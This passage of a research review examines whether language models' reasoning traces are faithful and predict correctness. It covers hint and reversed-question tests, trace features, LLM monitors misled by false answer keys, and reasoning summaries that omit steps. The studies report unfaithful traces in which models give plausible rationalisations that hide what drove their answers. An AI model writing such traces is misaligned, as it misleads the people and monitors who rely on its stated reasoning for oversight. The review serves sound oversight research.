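Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases failed, usually on the second part. A typical example is what Han and colleagues call a silent correction, in which the planted argument leads to B but the model's answer is A, without any statement that the argument was wrong. Disagreement between trace and answer was comparatively rare without a planted argument, which agrees with Ovalle and colleagues' findings for English multiple-choice questions.

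The 49.7% should be interpreted with care because of the third part of the definition. If a model spots the planted mistake, explains it, and returns to its original answer, neither the conclusion of its trace nor its answer has changed, so it counts as unfaithful. Yet this is the best thing the model could have done, and the trace is about as informative as a reader could want. Silent correction is worse for the reader, who sees the error but never learns that the model dropped it, but it is still better than a wrong answer.

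Faithfulness was lowest in mathematics (28%) and code (24%), compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to abandon a wrong path in a mathematical problem, often without mentioning the change in the trace, but can keep defending the planted position in a legal one. If so, models are most likely to recover from a flawed trace in the fields where a reader can most easily check the steps.

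Further training with reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness in both model families where Han and colleagues could compare versions, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Similarly, the maze model's traces got worse as its answers improved.

Han and colleagues also report that accuracy and faithfulness are almost unrelated once they adjust for differences between models and tasks. The correlation was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31). It compares average scores for combinations of model and task, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is more likely to be correct when its trace is faithful. Their measure also counts some wrong answers as faithful, since a model that follows a planted error will get the answer wrong.

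### Hints and reversed questions

Other experiments change the question instead of the trace, so that something unrelated to the argument determines the answer. In the hint test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is B". If the remark changes the answer to B, a faithful trace would mention the remark. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often wrote a reasonable-looking argument for the suggested option without mentioning the suggestion.

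Reasoning models seem to do better at this. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. But the comparison used only one kind of hint, the user's opinion, and one benchmark. Hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such tests plant one known cue and look for one predefined behaviour. It describes a search that used no planted cues and found many more unfaithful traces in a small Qwen model. Some of these traces gave no false reason but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the model's choice from them.

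Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided hints by asking each question in both directions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It reasoned that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, so the river can't be further south, and it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means nothing for places on different continents.

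They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions like this. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no for that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
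| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last three are reasoning models, and their rates are very low. All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones are not always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The threshold is strict, so a model can contradict itself on many more pairs than the table shows.

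The models may settle on an answer first and then look for reasons. Alternatively, different wordings of a question might lead them to recall different facts, and their answers might differ because of those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but they could partly detect the bias in the models' internal activity before the trace began, which favours the first explanation.

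On an unfaithful pair, the model writes plausible arguments for both a correct answer and a wrong one. A reader who sees only one of them will probably find it convincing, so the reader can't use plausibility to tell which answer is correct. Asking the question the other way round can distinguish them, at least when the question has an opposite.

### Valid arguments for answers chosen in advance

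An unfaithful trace can still predict very well whether the answer is correct. The earlier count of the multiples of 4, for example, was unfaithful but valid. A model can pick an answer for a bad reason and then prove it, but only if the answer is true.

Suppose a model always gives the answer a user suggests, the suggestion is right 70% of the time, and the model then writes an argument that doesn't mention the suggestion. The argument is valid 80% of the time when the answer is correct and can't be valid when it is wrong. Every trace is unfaithful, but all the answers with valid arguments are correct, compared with 32% of the others. The unfaithfulness therefore doesn't stop a reader who can check the steps from using them to judge the answer.

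A reader who can't check the arguments gets almost no help from them in predicting whether an answer is correct. If 70% of all answers are correct, and the arguments look convincing for 90% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones, an answer with a convincing argument is correct 74% of the time.

This defence of unfaithful traces works best in mathematics. In medicine, a model that has already chosen pneumonia as its diagnosis can list four findings that fit and leave out two that don't. A physician who checks each line will find it true, but can't detect the omission without the patient's record. When evidence only makes a conclusion probable, readers need some assurance that the trace includes the evidence against the answer as well as the evidence for it.

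### The dispute over whether traces are reasoning

Based on their own group's experiments on mazes and question answering, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should have an answer checked rather than use their reading of the trace to decide how far to trust it. Any sense a trace makes, they argue, may be an accidental by-product of training on text that people wrote, and so is no basis for trust. They suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a person. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory.

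They also cite experiments by others, including Dacheng Li and colleagues, who trained a model on traces in which most of the mathematical operations were wrong. The model still improved greatly over the untrained version. But results like this, and those from the mazes, are about what a model needs in training. They don't establish how well a finished model's traces predict whether its answers are correct, and in the maze data the prediction was mostly good.

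A paper published by Apple in 2025 reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck, who holds that OpenAI's models reason as a person would, told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong, that they came from a quirk in the training of models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Even if he is right, his reply does not address the experiments on wrong traces, which concern the link between the trace and the answer.

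His broader worry is still reasonable. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results from small open models may not carry over to the best current ones.

A better argument for taking traces seriously is that models need them to solve hard problems. A language model uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that writing intermediate tokens lets such a model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Merrill also says that nothing guarantees a trace is meaningful. The two claims are compatible because the model has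 to store intermediate results, but not necessarily in a form that a person would read correctly.

*State over Tokens* (2025) also takes a middle position. It describes the trace as the state of a computation, which the model passes from one step to the next, and warns against assuming that the model uses the text according to its English meaning. The maze models trained on swapped traces are an extreme case, because they needed the text but not its information about any maze.

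The evidence so far suggests that ordinary models are not often like that. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that meaningless filler text raised accuracy by up to 13 points on simple artificial tasks but could not match a written-out trace. In the experiments by Ballon and colleagues, random text gave almost no benefit, and a trace for the wrong question was often worse than no trace. On problems hard enough to need a trace, its content does seem to help produce the answer, so an uncorrected error in it should make the answer less likely to be correct.

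Bubeck's claim about current models is difficult to check from outside. The experiments in this section require putting altered text into a model's own trace, but Han and colleagues note that commercial providers often attach a signature to the trace, which lets the providers' software reject an edited one. When Han and colleagues put the altered reasoning in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

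## Visible features of traces and their correlation with correctness

With little effort or expertise, readers can see whether a trace is long and whether it contains self-corrections, expressions of uncertainty or a test of the result. Even a modest correlation between these features and correctness would be useful, because most readers can't edit a trace to see what happens to the answer, and many can't check its steps.

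Nyandwi and colleagues compared these features most directly. They collected 15,282 traces on six benchmarks from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models were reasoning models, and seven could read images as well as text. They used GPT-4o to mark which features each trace contained.

The table gives results for the text-only models. Its last two columns give the within-question comparison described earlier for two versions of a small Qwen model.

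| Feature of the trace | Correct when present | Correct when absent | Lift, in points | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 | +31 | +52 |
| Keeps track of its goals | 76.8% | 24.3% | +52.5 | +41 | +43 |
| Cites evidence from the question | 70.9% | 21.8% | +49.1 | +30 | +27 |
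| Plans the solution | 67.1% | 40.8% | +26.3 | +12 | +14 |
| Corrects itself | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 | +27 | +8 |
| Tests several hypotheses | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 | +5 | +3 |
| Expresses doubt | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 | +1 | −9 |

The feature with the largest lift is whether a model's confidence matches the strength of its reasoning. This is hard to see in a trace, because a reader has to judge how strong the reasoning is. Planning, self-correction, hypothesis testing and doubt have much smaller lifts but are easier to spot, because phrases such as "step 1", "wait", "alternatively" and "I'm not sure" mark them.

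The models that read images show the same contrast. Accuracy was almost the same whether or not a trace mentioned details of the image (−3 points), but it differed by 61 points depending on whether those details were accurate.

### Why the largest figure is doubtful

GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces, which may have inflated some of the lifts. The published counts give more reason to suspect this for the confidence label.

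Under GPT-4o's instructions, a model that hesitates over a weak argument has well-matched confidence, so that label should appear on a fair number of wrong answers. The text-only models expressed doubt in 31% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, yet GPT-4o gave the confidence label to only 0.6% of those traces. It seems more likely that GPT-4o seldom gave credit to a trace whose answer it knew to be wrong than that the models' doubts were almost always out of proportion to the weakness of their arguments.

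GPT-4o also judged whether the steps of each trace were valid, and that label had a lift of 70 points. Confidence that merely tracks the reasoning would be unlikely to predict whether the answer is correct better than the reasoning does.

Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty, but the judge's knowledge of the answer can still bias its ratings. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias either. Nyandwi and colleagues checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with 95% of GPT-4o's decisions on six of the features, but raters who know the answer can share the same bias. The figures for doubt and self-correction are probably more reliable, since a judge can recognize "I'm not sure" without knowing whether the answer is right.

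### Doubt and self-correction

Two traces from the Qwen model show why doubt is hard to interpret. In the first, the model had to work out which way a skater faces after starting north and spinning 2,250 degrees to her right. It correctly found that this is six full turns and another 90 degrees, but then wavered between east and west, wrote that it was confused, and answered incorrectly. In the second, it had trouble with a formula for an angle that doesn't work when *x* = 0. It worked out the angle another way, got the same result, and answered correctly. Both traces count as expressing doubt, but the model resolved its doubt only in the second.

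The mix of models also affects the figures. Among the models that read images, doubt has a lift of −16 points across all traces, but −30 among the reasoning models and −25 among the ordinary ones. The combined figure is closer to zero because the reasoning models express doubt far more often and are also more accurate, so the doubtful traces come disproportionately from the better models. For someone who uses a single model, doubt is therefore likely to be a stronger warning than it is in the combined data.

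Doubt in a trace is partly a sign that the question is hard, so it is less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

These results come from small models. To test larger ones, Nyandwi and colleagues gave the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond to seven frontier models from five providers and labelled whether each visible response expressed doubt. Responses that did were correct 51.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the others. This result is more relevant to users of hosted models, who usually see only the response. But each model answered each question only once, so part of the 23-point difference probably arises because harder questions lead to both more doubt and more errors.

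Telling a model to voice its doubts can lower its accuracy. When Nyandwi and colleagues instructed the reasoning version of Qwen to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. More than nine in ten traces then expressed doubt, so its presence no longer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

Self-correction is an ambiguous sign because it shows both that the model made a mistake and that it noticed one. On balance, it is a mildly good sign. Its lift was positive for reasoning models (+16.5 points), ordinary models (+5.5), and the frontier models on GPQA Diamond (+14). Within single questions, the lift rose to +27 for the reasoning version of Qwen. We would expect this if hard questions prompt more corrections and so lower the lift measured across questions. The size of the effect is unstable,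 however. On mathematics problems with images, it fell from +30 points for the smallest Qwen models (2 billion parameters) to +6 for those with 32 billion. Larger models may make fewer mistakes that need correcting, or may check steps that were already right.

### Recovery after a detected error

Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often the answer was correct when GPT-4o had found a failure in the trace. They report that on three of the six benchmarks, reasoning models recovered from these failures more than twice as often as ordinary models.

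The term "recovery" is misleading because it can include traces in which the model repaired nothing. A lucky guess, one of the failures on GPT-4o's list, has a correct answer by definition and therefore always counts as a recovery.

The published rates allow an estimate of how much this matters. On MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, the reasoning models got 81.4% of answers right. If they were right 98% of the time when GPT-4o found no failure in the trace (the reported range is 96% to 99%), then it found a failure in about 29% of traces. Of those traces, 40.8% still ended in a correct answer, or about 12% of all traces. Lucky guesses account for 8 of those 12 percentage points. The table repeats this calculation for the other benchmarks. The first three benchmarks in the table use only text, and the last three use images.

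| Benchmark | Reported recovery, reasoning models | Reported recovery, ordinary models | Without lucky guesses, reasoning | Without lucky guesses, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% | 19% | 6% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% | 6% | 1% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% | 3% | 3% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 45.9% | 47.5% | 22% | 7% |
| MMMU (knowledge) | 32.9% | 33.8% | 17% | 11% |
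| VisualPuzzles (puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% | 6% | 2% |

By these estimates, lucky guesses make up between 59% and 91% of the recoveries. Without them, the apparent advantage of ordinary models on LogiQA2 disappears, while the advantage of reasoning models in mathematics grows. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute the LogiQA2 advantage to shortcuts that happen to work on logic questions. This fits the estimates, because an answer reached by skipping the argument is easily labelled a lucky guess.

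If one of these traces contains a real error, its answer should therefore be wrong at least three times out of four. In the physics audit described earlier, 22% of flawed traces reached a correct answer, about the same as the highest estimate here. The rates may be low partly because the judge had information about which answers were wrong and checked those traces more closely for failures.

Among traces with a failure, those with a self-correction recovered 39 percentage points more often than those without. This figure doesn't measure how often the correction fixed the mistake, because it also includes the lucky guesses, and 46% of those in the text-only models contained a self-correction.

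### Exploring and checking

A label such as "corrects itself" records whether something happened, but not how much of the trace it took up or what came next. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) recorded both in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They borrowed a scheme that Schoenfeld developed from videotapes of people solving mathematics problems aloud, and had GPT-5 sort every sentence into one of eight kinds of work, such as analysing the problem, exploring ideas, calculating, or verifying a result. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 86% of a test set of 7,067 sentences.

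They then took 500 traces from five open reasoning models working on olympiad-level mathematics and fitted a statistical model to predict whether each answer was correct from the length of the trace, the share of each kind of work, and how often each kind followed each of the others. The weights below show the direction and relative strength of each association, not percentage points of accuracy.

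| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exploring, followed by a remark on how the work is going | +0.41 |
| Exploring, followed by analysis | +0.31 |
| Share of the trace spent verifying | +0.21 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Exploring, followed directly by the answer | −0.41 |
| Exploring, followed directly by verifying | −0.45 |
| Share of the trace spent exploring | −0.54 |

Traces full of words like "maybe" and "suppose" are less likely to end in a correct answer, particularly when the model goes straight from a tentative idea to its answer. A correct answer is more likely if the model first reviews its reasoning so far. Verification is associated with correct answers overall, but with wrong ones when it immediately follows exploration, perhaps because the model is testing an idea before working out what it implies.

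These weights come from 75 features and only 500 traces, so the smaller ones could easily change with another sample. The statistical model also does not control for which problem each trace was about. Solvers explore when they don't see which method to use, so the large negative weight on exploration may mostly reflect problems that were too hard for the models.

The amount of verification in a trace has a similar weakness as a predictor of correctness. Verification made up 56% of the text that the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B produced on a set of easy school word problems, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. For this model, many checks in a trace may mainly indicate that the question was easy. DeepSeek-R1's share was about the same on both sets (8% and 10%), so a reader needs to know how a model's checking varies with difficulty before drawing conclusions from how much a trace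 contains.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, also found more checking before correct answers. They gave 30 problems that require no special knowledge to 15 models and to people who thought aloud. GPT-4.1 then scored the transcripts for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Adjusted for length, verification averaged 0.79 in the models' correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones. Backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier step to correct it, averaged 0.34 and 0.13 respectively.

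The size of these differences is uncertain. Only ten of the 30 problems were story problems with a clear structure. The other 20 asked for a diagnosis or an analysis of a case, such as why a friend is slow to reply to messages. The models checked their work much less on those 20, so if they were also wrong more often on those, the gap in verification would partly come from the type of problem. For questions without a verifiable answer, a response counted as correct if GPT-4.1 approved it after comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

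This way of marking also makes a result from their much larger collection of traces harder to interpret. The link between the 28 elements and success was on average 2.4 times as strong on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones. A model that marks essay-like answers may give higher marks to the same signs of careful reasoning that another model is counting, so the stronger link may not mean that visible features are most useful where steps are hardest to check.

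Visible features can also predict correctness because they indicate which model wrote the trace. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model describe the habits that distinguished pairs of reasoning models, then trained a simple classifier to identify the model from those habits. The classifier was 80% to 93% accurate at distinguishing traces by the smallest Qwen3 model from traces by the largest. The smaller models tended to repeat the same information, switch hypotheses and lose track of their reasoning. In a collection that mixes strong and weak models, frequent changes of direction will therefore correlate with wrong answers, even if they don't within any single model's traces.

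This can't explain everything, because Nyandwi and colleagues found broadly the same ranking of features inside individual models. The habits themselves may also lower accuracy. When Chen and colleagues steered smaller Qwen3 models towards the style of the largest, the smaller models' accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3% to 5.7%.

Checking and correction tend to accompany correct answers in every study that measured them. The results for exploration are less consistent. In the mathematics traces, the share of the trace spent on exploration is the strongest negative predictor of correctness, but Nyandwi and colleagues found that testing several hypotheses made almost no difference. Both results could hold if considering an alternative is harmless but spending half the trace on alternatives is harmful.

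### Length

Across different questions, longer traces more often end in wrong answers, mainly because harder questions lead to both longer traces and more errors. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The table shows how accuracy and the average number of tokens changed with difficulty for two of the models.

| Difficulty | GPT-5, correct | GPT-5, tokens | Kimi K2, correct | Kimi K2, tokens |
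|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Easy | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Normal | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Hard | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

Trace length is informative only relative to what the same model usually writes. Distrusting every Kimi K2 trace above 50,000 tokens would work well, but mainly because it would identify hard puzzles. The same rule would fail for GPT-5, which wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average even for the puzzles it nearly always got wrong.

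Part of the relationship between trace length and correctness remains within a single question. *Don't Overthink it* found that correct answers to the same question still tend to have shorter traces, probably because some traces start with a good approach and finish quickly, while others start with a bad one and grow longer as more approaches fail.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* tested whether failed attempts matter more than the length they add to a trace, by measuring the fraction of steps that belong to abandoned lines of reasoning. This fraction predicted correctness better than length did and was useful for choosing among several answers. Deleting the abandoned steps from a trace also improved accuracy, which suggests that a failed attempt can cause later errors even after the model abandons it. A reader can apply this finding by estimating how much of a long trace consists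 of abandoned attempts.

The correlation between short traces and correct answers doesn't imply that making a model write less will make it more accurate. Suppose that on some question, 60% of a model's attempts start well, take 5,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 40% start badly, take 12,000 tokens and are right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 70%, and a user who picks a short trace gets a correct answer 90% of the time. If the user instead stops every attempt at 5,000 tokens, the attempts that started well are still right 90% of the time, but the others lose the tokens they needed to recover. If the accuracy of those attempts drops to 20%, overall accuracy falls to 62%.

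Developers usually shorten traces by training the model further rather than by cutting the traces off, and this training changes what the traces contain. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with three versions of it that other researchers had trained to produce shorter traces.

| Version | Tokens per response | Tokens spent verifying | Share spent verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
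| Original | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% |

All three methods cut verification proportionally more than they cut the trace as a whole. L1 removed 75% of the text but 85% of the verification, along with most of the loops in which the model analyses, checks and analyses again. A short trace from the original model may be a sign that the problem went smoothly, but L1 keeps nearly all traces short, so their length is little evidence of this.

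### Structure

Two traces of similar length can differ in how directly they reach the answer. Berdoz and colleagues measured this by converting each trace into a network of claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", with links from each claim to those the model derived from it. They then calculated how concentrated the flow of the argument is:

η = (log *V* − *H*) / (log *V* − log *C*)

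Here *V* is the number of claims in the trace, *C* is the smallest number of claims that can state the solution, and *H* is the entropy of the flow. When the flow is spread evenly over all the claims, *H* reaches its maximum of log *V* and η is 0. η is 1 when the flow is spread evenly over only *C* claims. For a trace of 100 claims and a solution that can be stated in 10, a flow spread evenly over 30 claims gives an η of about 0.5.

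A program can check most of the claims against the puzzle, so this study doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of their truth. Traces with a higher η had a larger share of true claims, and their first error came later in the chain of deductions. η did not correlate significantly with length. Longer traces made more verification claims for each claim that supported the solution, so the extra length went largely into checking.

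These correlations are with the accuracy of the claims, not of the final answer, and a reader can't calculate η by eye. Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, once with a wandering trace and once with a focused one. A focused trace is probably a better sign than a short one, but a wandering trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that the traces most closely associated with success began by identifying the relevant facts and constraints. The most common opening was to draw inferences immediately, which 36% of traces did on algorithmic problems and 45% did on diagnostic ones. When they instructed models to follow the order typical of successful traces, the strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems but weaker models got worse, which suggests that a good opening helps only models that can carry out the steps that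 follow.

### Coherence and ease of reading

In the comparison by Li, Kargupta and colleagues, people explaining their reasoning aloud averaged 1.81 out of 2 for logical coherence in correct attempts and 1.02 in incorrect ones. The models' incorrect traces were nearly as coherent as their correct ones, averaging only 0.18 lower.

A trace is coherent if its steps are consistent with one another, even if the first step is false. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models produce locally consistent text by default, so a trace can stay coherent when the reasoning has failed. Coherent traces are usually easier to follow, so ease of reading is unlikely to predict correctness much better than coherence does.

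When people answered incorrectly, they also spent more of their reasoning judging their own abilities, goals and progress (25%, compared with 17% when they were right), and some remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. The models showed no significant difference of this kind, so someone who has learned to recognize when a person is struggling will miss many of a model's failures.

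## How well automated readers predict correctness

A trace can be tidy, coherent and full of checks and still contain the error that makes its answer wrong, so predicting whether the answer is correct requires checking the steps. A language model can do this even for traces that few people would read to the end. Researchers call a model used this way a monitor.

### Eight monitors on the same traces

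Yeadon and colleagues gave eight monitors the 237 physics solutions from their audit. Each monitor received the question and the numbered solution but no reference answer. It had to decide whether the solution contained an error, name the first faulty step, and estimate the probability of an error on a scale from 0 to 100.

The eight monitors had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637 at detecting errors, where 0.5 is chance. On average, they caught 62% of the flawed traces and passed 66% of the sound ones, but scores varied widely between monitors. Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 0.595 and 0.644, and the table gives the scores of the other five. The table's last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show approximately how well each monitor's verdict predicted whether the answer was correct.

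| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | AUC for errors | Answers correct when it passed the trace | Answers correct when it flagged the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | 0.473 | 92% (of only 13 traces) | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | 0.514 | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | 0.536 | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | 0.816 | 90% | 34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | 0.901 | 91% | 16% |

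Overall, 65% of the answers were correct, and a verdict from Qwen3-32B didn't help predict which ones. A verdict from Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the chance that an answer was correct to 91% or lowered it to 16%.

The monitors were much worse at locating the error. On average they identified the right step in 26% of the flawed traces, flagged the trace but placed the error too early or too late in 36%, and missed the error in 38%. Some of this is due to the labels, since even physicists often disagree about the first faulty step. But on the 19 traces where the physicists and the labelling models independently chose the same step, the monitors identified it only 38% of the time.

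If a monitor solves the problem itself, it can correctly flag a trace whose answer differs from its own without finding the error. Fable 5's results are consistent with this. It flagged 83% of the traces with wrong answers but, judging by its overall rate, probably fewer than half of the flawed traces with correct answers, where comparing answers wouldn't help. However, the errors in the traces with correct answers were mostly minor or repaired, so they would have been harder to spot anyway.

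### Giving the monitor the answer

In another condition, Yeadon and colleagues also gave the monitors the reference answer and told them it was known to be correct. They warned the monitors that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796, but nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers.

| | Without the answer | With the certified answer |
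|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces with wrong answers that the monitors caught | 65% | 95% |
| Flawed traces with correct answers that the monitors caught | 52% | 44% |
| Sound traces that the monitors passed | 66% | 76% |

The fall from 52% to 44% could be chance (the 95% interval for the change runs from −20 to +3 points), but there is no sign of an improvement. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B could barely tell a flawed trace from a sound one. When given the answer, it caught 96% of the traces with wrong answers, compared with 99% for Fable 5. Among traces with correct answers, the average balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it.

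Providing an answer raised balanced accuracy to 0.712 even when the prompt described the answer as unverified and included an instruction not to trust it. This increase was about half of that from the certified answer.

Monitors identified the faulty step slightly more often when they gave a verdict before seeing the correct answer (42% of flawed traces) than when they had the answer from the start (38%). They still used the answer mainly to check the conclusion. Of the traces they had initially passed, they flagged 94% of those with wrong answers after seeing the correct one, but only 18% of the flawed traces with correct answers.

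### Swapping the answer

Flawed traces with correct answers also differ in other ways from flawed traces with wrong answers, so this comparison can't prove that the monitors were checking conclusions. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each trace fixed and changed only the answer given as correct in the prompt. They tested seven monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its interface doesn't let users turn off the randomness of its output.

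For 82 traces with wrong answers, the monitors were told that the trace's wrong answer was correct. They flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. Even the strongest monitors were misled. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces when given no answer, but only 19% when given the trace's wrong answer as correct.

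In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact first error in a trace without seeing an answer. The monitors passed only 2 of those traces when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false answer that matched the trace, so the false answer often led a model to pass a trace whose first error it had already identified.

For each of 50 sound traces, Yeadon and colleagues also told the monitors that a wrong answer, given by another model to the same question, was correct. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 199 cases, a monitor flagged a trace that it had passed when given the true answer, and in 165 of these (83%) it located the error in a middle step instead of the conclusion. Unless the labels missed real errors, the monitors fabricated these errors to explain the mismatch.

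A monitor can reasonably rely on an answer it has been told is correct. If that information is reliable, a trace's agreement with the answer is good evidence that the trace is sound, as the audits show. But it is a mistake to treat the monitor's verdict as an independent check of the argument. The physics audit found errors in real answer keys, so monitors can be told that a wrong answer is correct outside experiments too.

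### What this means for studies whose raters knew the answer

The pooled results from the eight monitors indicate how much an answer key can distort a study. Without the key, answers were correct about 77% of the time when a monitor passed the trace and 52% when it flagged it, a lift of 25 points. With the key, the figures were about 96% and 35%, a lift of 61 points. Someone who gave these monitors the key and used them as raters would report that good reasoning is a strong sign of a correct answer, even though more than half of the lift would come from the key.

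This weakness was suspected earlier in the studies by Nyandwi and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, and by Bassett and colleagues. The swapped-answer test makes the suspicion much stronger because it shows the effect with the traces unchanged and in models more capable than GPT-4o. It doesn't show how large the effect was in those studies, which used other tasks and asked the judge other questions. Showing judges the answer key may also make audits undercount traces that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and it may be part of why the three-model jury accepted the false analysis of C code.

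### What a trace adds to the question and answer

A monitor can predict correctness well without using the trace. A strong model given only the question and the answer could solve the problem itself and compare answers, and a weak one could guess from the topic that the question is hard. To measure what the trace contributes, an experimenter has to compare predictions made with and without the trace.

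*How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026), cited by Yeadon and colleagues, measured how much reasoning summaries and full traces improve predictions of whether an answer is correct. The improvement depended substantially on the reader's strength and on whether the reader could see the prompt.

Both results make sense. A reader without the question can learn from the trace what the question was and how hard it looked, which alone helps predict whether the answer is correct. Showing that reader the question would make part of the trace redundant. The trace may help most when the reader can check a solution but not find one, because a weak reader can't follow the argument and a very strong one may not need it. Yeadon and colleagues add that predictions across many questions can rely on differences in difficulty, so they kept each trace fixed while changing what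 the monitor knew.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* addresses a related question. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint or cheated on a task. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model that wrote the trace. OpenAI's paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitors by multiplying the share of positive cases they catch by the share of negative cases they correctly leave unflagged, so random guessing gets 0.25. Monitors that read the trace did significantly better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and their scores tended to rise with the length of the trace.

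This doesn't imply that a long trace makes correctness easier to predict. The final answer may contain no evidence that a model used a hint, whereas a capable reader can sometimes establish whether the answer is correct without seeing any trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that verbose traces make weak models worse at oversight. It proposes testing legibility by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's trace and seeing whether it can complete the task.

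### What summaries leave out or change

Users of hosted models can usually give a monitor only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the step that went wrong. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries Claude models displayed were a small fraction of the length of the hidden reasoning, and that the summary for one competition math problem covered only the formatting of the answer.

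A summary can omit information or distort it, and these failures need separate measures. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) defines one measure for each, for summaries that a model writes to continue from later. A program extracts items, such as recorded values, from the trace and the summary. Source-item recall is the share of the trace's items that the summary keeps. The bad-item rate concerns summary items that are absent from the trace or conflict with it.

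A trace that counts the multiples of 4 from 10 to 50 might record the five values 12, 48, 3, 12 and 10. A summary that keeps only 12, 48 and 10 has 60% recall and no wrong values, and a reader can still reconstruct the argument from it. If the summary instead gives the last multiple as 44, the reader will find an error that the model never made. It is worse for someone who relies on the answer if the summarizer silently corrects a false step, because that removes the evidence of the error.

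Li and colleagues, in their paper on oversight, distinguish two failures that look the same from outside. The relevant reasoning may exist but be missing from the text the monitor receives, or it may be there but be too hard for the monitor to use. A better monitor can fix only the second failure.

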